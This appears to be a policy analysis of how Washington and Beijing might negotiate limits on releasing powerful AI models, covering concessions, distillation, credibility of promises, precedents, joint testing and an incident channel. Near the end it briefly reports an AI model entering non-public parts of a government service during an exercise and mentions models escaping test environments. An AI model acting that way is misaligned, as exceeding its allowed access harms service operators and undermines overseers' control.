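Equal limits would barely restrict American companies for now, because the two governments could set a threshold that no American open model has reached. Later, the limits would prevent companies that had invested in open models from publishing their best ones. The administration would also have to publicly qualify its support for open models.

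The offer would do little to protect China for now. But without it, Beijing would be accepting a restriction that applied only to Chinese companies, and other concessions probably could not make up for that.

### Limits on Mythos, or access to it

A limit on closed models would address Beijing's worries more directly. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written before the May summit, proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model crosses a clearly defined threshold above the state of the art. The United States would observe the period first, and China would promise to do the same if its models overtook the American ones. During this period, a company like Anthropic would withhold general access while software makers fixed the flaws its model could find.

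Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos in April without any agreement, so the idea is workable. But a binding rule would delay sales of the best American models, and Curi and Caputo report that the administration has flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow down. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. The rule would also leave the National Security Agency free to use a model during the catch-up period, the use Chinese officials reportedly fear most.

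Giving Chinese defenders access to Mythos looks no easier. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and Fable. It later lifted the order for Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. The analyst Paul Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

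*Before parity* suggests a version that would not give China the model itself. Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos to test the code of a few important Chinese companies, with a cap on usage. In return, China would show restraint, which the essay ties mainly to its conduct in cyberspace. Beijing would probably refuse, because a Chinese bank would have to show its code, and every flaw in it, to an American company whose engineers have reportedly helped the NSA prepare Mythos for offensive operations.

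K3.1 Pro has also made this offer less valuable, because Chinese defenders can now run on their own machines a model that did about as well as Mythos 5 in the British tests. They would gain more from newer American models, but Washington has even more reason to protect those. The United States could more realistically offer to warn Chinese software makers about flaws that American models find in their products. This would not give China access to the models, but American intelligence agencies might want to keep some of the flaws secret for their own use.

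### Blacklists, testing and trade

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Bessent threatened sanctions over stolen technology. China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington suppressed Chinese AI companies. Washington could offer not to add a developer to the Entity List as long as the developer kept to the release limit. This would cost the US Treasury nothing, and the Commerce Department could quickly reverse it after a breach. Taking Z.ai off the list would be a more tangible concession.

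However, Beijing regards the threat as illegitimate, so it may see little value in a promise not to carry it out. The president also can't promise that Congress will drop its own bills against Chinese models.

The United States could most easily offer help with testing, because Bessent has already proposed exchanging methods. According to *MAD problem*, some people in China worry that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain Chinese technology. Starting with models that are already public would reduce that worry.

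The exchange would still be too small a reward for withholding a leading model. It may also be hard to turn into a deal. Asia Society points out that neither China nor the United States has a single body that combines technical testing with authority over national security. The specialists who agreed on a test might therefore have no power to promise anything about releases.

Washington could also offer a concession outside AI, since the officials negotiating on AI also negotiate tariffs. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that progress on farm trade would be easier than on AI or chips and could build trust. But if a limit on releasing models depended on a tariff deal, a dispute over farm purchases could end the limit too.

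### The dispute over distillation

Washington also demands that Chinese AI companies stop distilling American models. In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation is common and not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

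In April, the White House made the complaint official in a memo accusing foreign entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets. Michael Kratsios, its science director, argued that models built this way might lose their abilities as American companies got better at stopping the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

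According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitment. Later that month, Beijing in turn accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026).

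The dispute grew on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

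China's commerce ministry replied the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. In the fuller Chinese statement, also from Xinhua, the ministry complains that some American companies abuse their position by excluding whole regions in their user agreements.

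American developers also borrow from Chinese labs. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent ones that build products on Chinese open models. But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids the use it complains about. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of accessing its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, a practice that would be hard to defend as a standard technique. Alibaba had not responded to the allegation by the end of August.

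The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, stopping distillation would also delay dangerous abilities in open models, which is part of what a release limit is meant to do.

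The demands to end fraudulent accounts and to limit model releases fall on the same companies, which makes negotiation harder. The advisory names all four leading Chinese open-weight developers, so Beijing could easily see a release limit as the next step in a campaign against them. Washington also can't use the same concession twice. If it promises not to blacklist Moonshot in return for an end to fraudulent accounts, it can't offer Moonshot the same promise for delaying a release.

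If Washington has to choose between limiting releases and limiting distillation, it should use its concessions to get the release limit. American companies can fight distillation themselves by closing suspicious accounts and changing what their models reveal, but they can't stop Moonshot from publishing its own weights. The administration may well prioritize distillation instead, because it hurts American companies now and they complain about it loudly.

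### The argument for pressure first

McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks none of these offers would work yet. In an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, written before the May summit, he accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, but argues that Beijing is more afraid of falling further behind the United States. He put the gap at about eight months and says Beijing believes it can close it. He expects China to refuse any real constraint, or to accept one and break it, as long as it hopes to catch up and doesn't fear reprisal for cheating.

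He sees three ways to change this:

1. Washington could loosen chip controls and let China catch up. It would then have to hope that China kept its promises and did not turn its new abilities against the United States.
2. Washington could tighten the controls and widen its lead. Beijing might then fear American AI enough to accept limits in return for modest ones on the United States, and it would keep to them because it feared detection and punishment.
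3. Washington could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating.

McGuire calls the second way the only responsible one. He estimates that China will make about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms this year, and that much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months.

If he is right about the lead, pressure would be useful even if it produced no agreement. A lag of 18 months instead of eight would give defenders ten more months before each new ability reached Chinese open models, more than a 180-day delay would give.

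His argument applies less well to a limit on releases than to limits on development. Moonshot could keep training better models while withholding their weights, so China could still hope to catch up. Chinese companies publish weights partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. Tighter chip controls would worsen that shortage and could even encourage open releases.

There is also a good chance that pressure would make restraint look like surrender. Yuyuan Tantian already describes American talk of "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry publicly criticized Amodei's call in September for Washington to curb Chinese AI. McGuire himself notes that leading Chinese military strategists believe Soviet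 concessions in arms control talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. An official who believes that will be least willing to make concessions when China is falling behind. *Before parity* adds that China would have more reason to try sabotage if it were further behind.

McGuire's history supports his third way better than his second. He writes that US-Soviet talks produced nothing of substance until the missile crisis of 1962, and nine months later the two countries signed agreements on a hotline and on nuclear tests. The United States already had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union before the crisis, but that lead had not produced an agreement. However, nobody can plan on a crisis, and McGuire is right that waiting for one would be reckless.

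The H200 case is further evidence against relying on pressure. Beijing has shown that it will hold its own companies back to avoid depending on Washington, so the threat of losing American chips may frighten it less than McGuire expects. This evidence is limited, though, because Beijing was refusing second-tier chips on terms it disliked, and Chinese companies kept renting American chips in other countries. McGuire would cut off that supply too, and nobody knows how Beijing would react if he succeeded.

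The November rule on remote access was a small step toward tighter chip controls. Washington issued it on the day Trump left for Asia, and Xi still welcomed him warmly three days later, so such pressure evidently doesn't have to end the dialogue. But China announced no concession on AI releases. Washington may have good reasons to tighten chip controls, but it shouldn't count on them to make China accept a limit on releases.

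### When Beijing would accept

A simple calculation can show how an offer, the size of the request and Beijing's trust in Washington work together. It is an illustration, and all the numbers are in invented units. Beijing accepts a limit if

H + (1 − p)C > V + pE

- H is the harm to China that it avoids by its own restraint, such as attacks on Chinese hospitals.
- C is the value to Beijing of the American concessions.
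- V is the value of the releases it gives up, in money, prestige and influence.
- E is the extra loss if Washington breaks its word, for example because American companies publish their models while Chinese ones wait.
- p is the chance, in Beijing's judgement, that Washington will break its word.

The left side is what Beijing expects to gain, and the right side is what it expects to lose. Beijing gets H whatever Washington does, but it gets C only if Washington keeps its promise.

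Suppose that H is 2, C is 5, V is 4 and E is 3. Without a deal, Beijing would not restrain its companies, because it would give up 4 to gain 2. With a deal, if Beijing thinks the chance of betrayal is 20 percent, it gains 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 and loses 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6, so it accepts. At 50 percent, the gain falls to 4.5 and the loss rises to 5.5, so it refuses. The gain and loss are equal when p, the chance of betrayal, is (H + C − V) ÷ (C + E) = 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375, so Beijing accepts only if it thinks the chance is below 37.5 percent.

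If Washington asked for a delay instead of a ban, and V fell from 4 to 2, the break-even would rise to 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625. Beijing would then accept even if it thought Washington more likely than not to break its word. A delay may also protect China less than a ban, because attackers would eventually get the model. The table includes that case and one in which Washington keeps the ban but offers more.

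| Invented case | H | C | V | E | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Delay | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.625 |
| Delay that protects China half as well | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Ban with larger concessions | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |

Reducing the request by two units has a larger effect than increasing the offer by two, because Beijing is certain to keep whatever it doesn't have to give up but may not receive what Washington promises. To reach 0.625 while keeping the ban, Washington would have to raise its concessions from 5 units to more than 10.

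Officials can't measure these quantities, and different people in Beijing would value them differently. The calculation still gives a negotiator a reason to ask for less before offering more. It also favours concessions that reach China early, such as rented chips that start running when a company begins to withhold its weights, because Beijing wouldn't have to trust Washington to deliver them later.

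## Whether each side would believe the other's promises

Beijing will turn down even a generous offer if it thinks Washington is likely to break its word, and Washington has the same worry about Beijing. To judge a promise, each government has to consider how it would learn of a breach, what the other side would lose by committing one, and how earlier agreements turned out.

### What makes a promise believable

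A credible commitment is a promise that the other side has reason to believe. Sometimes the reason is that keeping the promise suits the government that made it. If it doesn't, others have to be able to notice a breach, and the government has to lose more than it gains by breaking the promise. The wording isn't enough, because a government that plans to cheat will use the same words as one that doesn't.

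A government that thinks only about gains and losses will keep a promise if

d × k > g

Here g is what a side would gain by breaking its promise, d is the chance that the other side finds out, and k is what the side that broke it would then lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing would gain 3 by publishing a forbidden model and lose 5 if caught. Outsiders would almost certainly notice, so suppose d is 0.95. The expected loss is then 4.75, which is more than the gain, and Beijing keeps its promise. Now suppose Washington promises not to use Mythos to break into Chinese networks, with the same gain and loss but only a 0.1 chance of discovery. The expected loss from cheating is 0.5, which is less than the gain of 3. Beijing can make the same calculation, so it would not believe the promise even if Washington meant it.

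| Promise | How the other side would learn of a breach |
|---|---|
| Companies in either country will not publish weights above the limit | Anyone can download the weights |
| Washington will not blacklist companies that comply | The Commerce Department publishes its list |
| Washington will keep rented chips available | The Chinese customer loses its service |
| Washington will not use closed models against Chinese systems | Rarely, since a break-in seldom shows which model helped |
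| Each government will report serious AI incidents | Only if a victim, journalist or spy finds out |

The United States could check whether China was keeping a promise to limit open-weight releases, but China would have no way to check an American pledge about Mythos, the subject of its greatest reported fear. Such a pledge would therefore do little to persuade China to agree. The United States would do better to offer concessions that China can verify, above all the same limit on American open models.

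If each country limited its open releases in exchange for the other doing the same, Beijing would also risk less by trusting Washington than Washington would by trusting Beijing. If Washington broke its word while Moonshot was holding back a model, Moonshot would have lost some months of sales and attention, but it could publish the weights the same day. If Moonshot broke the limit, nobody could recall the weights. Beijing would risk more if Chinese companies had come to depend on rented American chips during the agreement.

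Getting caught doesn't hurt a cheater unless somebody imposes a penalty, and a government's threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would also hurt that government. If Moonshot released a model's weights a month early, Washington would be unlikely to cancel the whole agreement, because that would free every other Chinese company to release theirs. It would be more willing to cut off Moonshot's rented chips for a few months, so that is the better threat to write into the agreement.

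### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets that could help its own companies compete. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The United States had been preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that summer, which gave China a reason to agree.

The best-known measurement came from the American security company FireEye, which reported in June 2016 that break-ins by 72 groups it believed were based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. American prosecutors had just charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces, so the pledge can't explain the whole decline. FireEye also counted only the break-ins it found, so it could not distinguish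 groups that had stopped from groups that had become harder to detect.

The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and firms that manage other companies' computers. Prosecutors said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials called the campaign a violation of the pledge. China denied the accusation, and no court has tested it because the men never stood trial.

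The 2015 pledge most likely helped for a while, when the threat of sanctions was fresh, then weakened as relations soured and Washington imposed tariffs anyway. Any agreement backed only by a threat could weaken in the same way. But the pledge is poor evidence about whether a Chinese company would publish forbidden weights, because publishing is public and hacking is done in secret. Washington took three years to bring its main public charge over the pledge, but it would notice an early release within hours. The precedent is more relevant to the risk that a company would secretly give withheld weights to a friendly hacking group.

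### The 2020 trade deal

In the Phase One trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Using trade statistics, Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics found that China bought 58 percent of the promised total. This was less than it would have bought at 2017 levels, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. It came closest on farm goods, at 83 percent, and did worst on energy, at 37 percent.

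Some of the shortfall was bad luck. The pandemic spread within weeks of the signing, Chinese tourists and students stayed at home, and Boeing could not deliver its 737 MAX. The targets were also very ambitious. China did better on promises that officials could keep by changing a rule. By October 2020, according to the US government, China had carried out 50 of 57 technical commitments on farm trade.

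A release limit is more like those technical commitments than like the purchases, because Beijing can tell a handful of AI companies to delay releases but can't make millions of buyers want American natural gas. The shortfall in purchases is therefore weaker evidence that China would break a release limit than it first appears.

The US response is more worrying. Anyone could see the shortfall in the monthly figures, and the deal allowed the United States to respond with tariffs. It never imposed any over the missed purchases, and its trade office did not open a formal investigation of China's compliance until October 2025, almost four years after the buying period ended. In the formula, d was close to 1 but k was close to zero. If the United States treated an early model release the same way, Chinese companies would soon learn to ignore the limit.

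In a video call on 6 November 2026, US officials again pressed China for progress on earlier promises, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Keep Official Trade Channel Open Amid Disputes* (2026).

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that was a runner-up in a contest, treats this as the starting point for more cooperation on AI but concedes that the statement was brief and non-binding. The statement provides for no inspections and contains no agreed definition of human control. Nobody has reported a breach, but outsiders could not easily detect one because both governments keep their nuclear command systems secret.

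The promise is believable anyway, because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so the gain from breaking it (g) is close to zero or negative. Negotiators can therefore learn little from the statement about open weights, because companies gain by publishing them.

The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced this November is weaker still. Reuters reported that Bessent told CNBC competition between the two countries would not affect it, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the understanding.

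The September agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel is a better model. The two governments published almost the same words within a day of each other, as passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Any release limit should start with matching texts in English and Chinese, because neither government can hold the other to a promise that only one has announced.

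### What Beijing has seen Washington do

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the bypass minor.

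The government partly reversed the order two weeks later by letting some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the export controls on both models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. But The Straits Times reported a week later that Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations.

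The order broke no promise to China, but it shows that access to an American model can end in an afternoon, which would lower the value of any offer to let Chinese defenders use one. It also shows that Washington can stop an American developer quickly, which should make a promise to restrain American companies somewhat more believable. However, the controls ended with a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do, including working with the government on future releases. If Washington restrained Amazon's open models through similar private understandings, Beijing would have no good way to know what they required.

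Chip policy has changed more often. Euronews (2026) recounts that Trump banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, although Nvidia had designed it to comply with earlier limits, and eased the ban in July. In January 2026, his administration opened the way for sales of the H200, roughly six times as powerful as the H20. About a day later, Chinese customs officers told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, according to reports cited in DirectIndustry's *The Chip Stalemate* (2026).

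Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of the chips. Beijing may have rejected the chips partly because it expected Washington to change its mind again, although it also wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. If that expectation influenced the decision, American offers of computing power are worth less to Beijing than they appear.

The United States has also left larger agreements. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was a party, even though international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris climate agreement together in September 2016. Trump announced a withdrawal nine months later, Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office. He also revoked Biden's main executive order on AI that day.

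In all these cases a new president dropped what his predecessor had agreed, so they are better evidence about what might happen after January 2029 than about whether Trump would keep a deal he made himself. The chip reversals are the better guide to the next two years. But the trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in late 2025 has lasted more than a year.

An American reversal would do less damage to an agreement to delay releases than to most agreements. Beijing would have to trust Washington only until the current waiting period ended, rather than for decades, and it could let its companies publish their models as soon as American companies did.

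### Suspicions about motive

Chinese officials and scholars have repeatedly said this year that American talk of safety may be a way to hold China back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May against using security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI, and Xi made a similar complaint in July.

Some Americans have given Chinese officials reason to distrust the talks. Jeannette Chu, a former export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the talks in July as a way to learn about China's successes and failures in AI. Without them, she said, Washington would lose the ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", as Chow reports. She was trying to persuade an American audience, but a Chinese security official could reasonably take her remark as a reason to keep knowledgeable people out of the talks.

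The mid-November chip rule will not have helped China trust American promises. On 9 November, Chinese experts quoted in Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage. About a week later, just before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to American chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who leads the AI talks, heads the Treasury, so he was also involved in the restriction.

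Beijing may also wonder which US officials' promises it can rely on, since a promise from one department is worth less if another can undo it. Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The Megaspeed case also adds to Washington's suspicion that Chinese companies will obey the letter of a rule but get round it through a third country.

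Many Americans suspect that Beijing uses talks on AI safety as leverage to get chips. The main evidence is that Chinese officials at the 2024 Geneva meeting reportedly would not discuss safety until Washington lifted its chip controls. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave American proposals for AI talks a "cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls.

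But Gewirtz also says that Beijing changed its mind once it saw little downside in talking, and the Lima statement followed while the chip controls stayed in place. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is hard to reconcile with a strategy of trading safety for any chips it can get. It may still want better chips, and the subject will probably come up in negotiations, but the evidence doesn't support the view that chips are the only reason China talks.

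Washington could trust Beijing more to keep a release limit if Beijing also feared the people the limit is meant to stop, because keeping it would then be in China's own interest. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested in the same ChinaTalk conversation that China worries less than the United States about foreign terrorists, and that its paranoia is mostly about the US government. He called his own idea half-baked, and Gewirtz and the host, Jordan Schneider, both disagreed with it. Gewirtz said Xi's party plans for the worst case more than any other government he knows. Schneider added that people in China can't freely discuss terrorism or organised crime in public, so their silence is weak evidence that they aren't worried.

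Since that conversation in May, the commerce ministry has named non-state actors as a danger, which counts against Sheehan's idea. But the ministry's draft also gives open releases an automatic licence. Until Beijing holds back a model because of that danger, Washington will have reason for doubt.

### Small steps, each in return for another

The two governments already build trust this way in trade. In November Washington extended to 10 January 2027 its suspension of a rule that would widen its export blacklist to the affiliates of listed companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In reply, China extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months, Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. Each side could see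 the other's step at once and reverse its own if the other cheated.

Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes something similar for AI in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and build from there. For open weights, the steps might run as follows, though this is only an illustration:

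1. One Chinese and one American company each publish their hacking test results 30 days before their next open release.
2. If both do so, each holds back the weights of its next strong model for 60 days.
3. If both wait, the governments negotiate a longer delay that covers every company.

The danger is that both governments publish test results for years, which requires little sacrifice, and keep postponing the first real limit, a delayed model release. A trade dispute could also stop the exchange. The first sign of trouble would be a step taken late or with a new condition. If either side lets the trade suspensions lapse in January, that would be a bad time to start a similar exchange on AI.

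### Laws in each country

Each country could write the limit into its own law instead of signing a treaty. Neither would have to accept foreign authority over its companies, and each could read the other's published law to see exactly what the other's companies must do.

China has restricted its own businesses at American request before. In December 2018, Xi promised Trump that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs, and the rule took effect in May 2019. American drug officials reported that direct shipments of finished fentanyl then fell sharply, but Chinese suppliers sold the ingredients to Mexican gangs, which made the drug themselves. Xi still listed counternarcotics among the successes of cooperation when he met Trump in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua. The case suggests that Beijing can enforce a narrow rule on its own businesses, but that they will shift to whatever the rule doesn't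 cover. If the rule limited open-weight releases, Chinese developers would probably release models through foreign partners.

An executive order would be quicker and easier to adopt than an American law, but a law would be more convincing because it would be harder to undo, and Beijing has watched presidents revoke executive orders. A court could also strike down the American limits. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the constitutional protection of free speech covers computer source code, and a company could argue that it covers model weights too. If that argument succeeded, Chinese companies might still be waiting to release their models after the American limits had ended. The agreement should state that China's duty ends if the American law is repealed or struck down.

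Anthropic said in its June statement that the US government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. That would help foreign governments as well as companies trust US commitments, since Beijing could read the statute.

A law limiting releases can also fail through its exceptions. A clause letting a president or minister waive the limit in the national interest would be an early warning, and a waiver for the first well-known model would be more worrying. In China, an earlier sign would be a final export catalogue that kept the automatic licence for even the strongest open models.

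### Testing published models together

Joint tests of models that are already public would let each government see how the other behaves when the results are unwelcome. If American testers reported that Amazon's Ergo was more dangerous than its developer had said, or Chinese testers said the same of Kimi, the other side would have a reason to trust their later reports. Favourable reports on their own country's models would give it much less reason to do so.

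Sheehan thinks technical exchanges on testing deserve most of the effort. He said in May that Chinese companies tested for severe risks far less thoroughly than American ones, partly because compulsory government rules took up so much of their attention. He wants Washington to help improve that testing even if the two countries never agree on limits, because Chinese models affect American security either way.

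He says the main difficulty is that someone who learns how to test a model for a dangerous ability may also learn something about how to build a model that has it. People in the field disagree about how serious this is, but Sheehan thinks the two sides can safely share fairly general methods. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that much more is possible yet. He said at the Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. Joint tests would supply some of that data.

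The exercise would fail if each side kept its best methods to itself and then declared its own models safe. It could also turn into propaganda, especially since a Chinese cybersecurity official has already accused unnamed countries of producing false test reports. Negotiators should worry if testers hand over scores without the settings needed to reproduce them, or if one government publicises a result before the other has checked it.

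### The incident channel

The incident channel is the only one of these measures that both governments have agreed to. They announced it alongside faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes found that the channel's staffing and threshold for alerts were still unclear in mid-November.

Those gaps could make the channel dangerous as well as useless. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached records tied to individual patients. The published terms do not specify whether Washington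 would have had to report the incident, or how quickly, if the service had been Chinese.

China Focus's essay is too hopeful in arguing that a similar channel for military AI would enforce itself because both countries are vulnerable. Each government gains much less from reporting its own accidents than from hearing about the other's, particularly if a report could lead to sanctions on the company involved. It would help if both governments promised not to punish a company for an incident it reports promptly.

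Existing hotlines have also failed when needed. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Regular contact makes such a refusal less likely, and *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for establishing that contact before a crisis. Operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, for example, sent each other test messages every hour.

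Under a release limit, the channel would matter most for reporting stolen weights within hours. The two governments could practise now by reporting less sensitive incidents, such as a model escaping its test environment. If either government learns of the other's next such escape from the press, it will have little reason to expect prompt notice of stolen weights.
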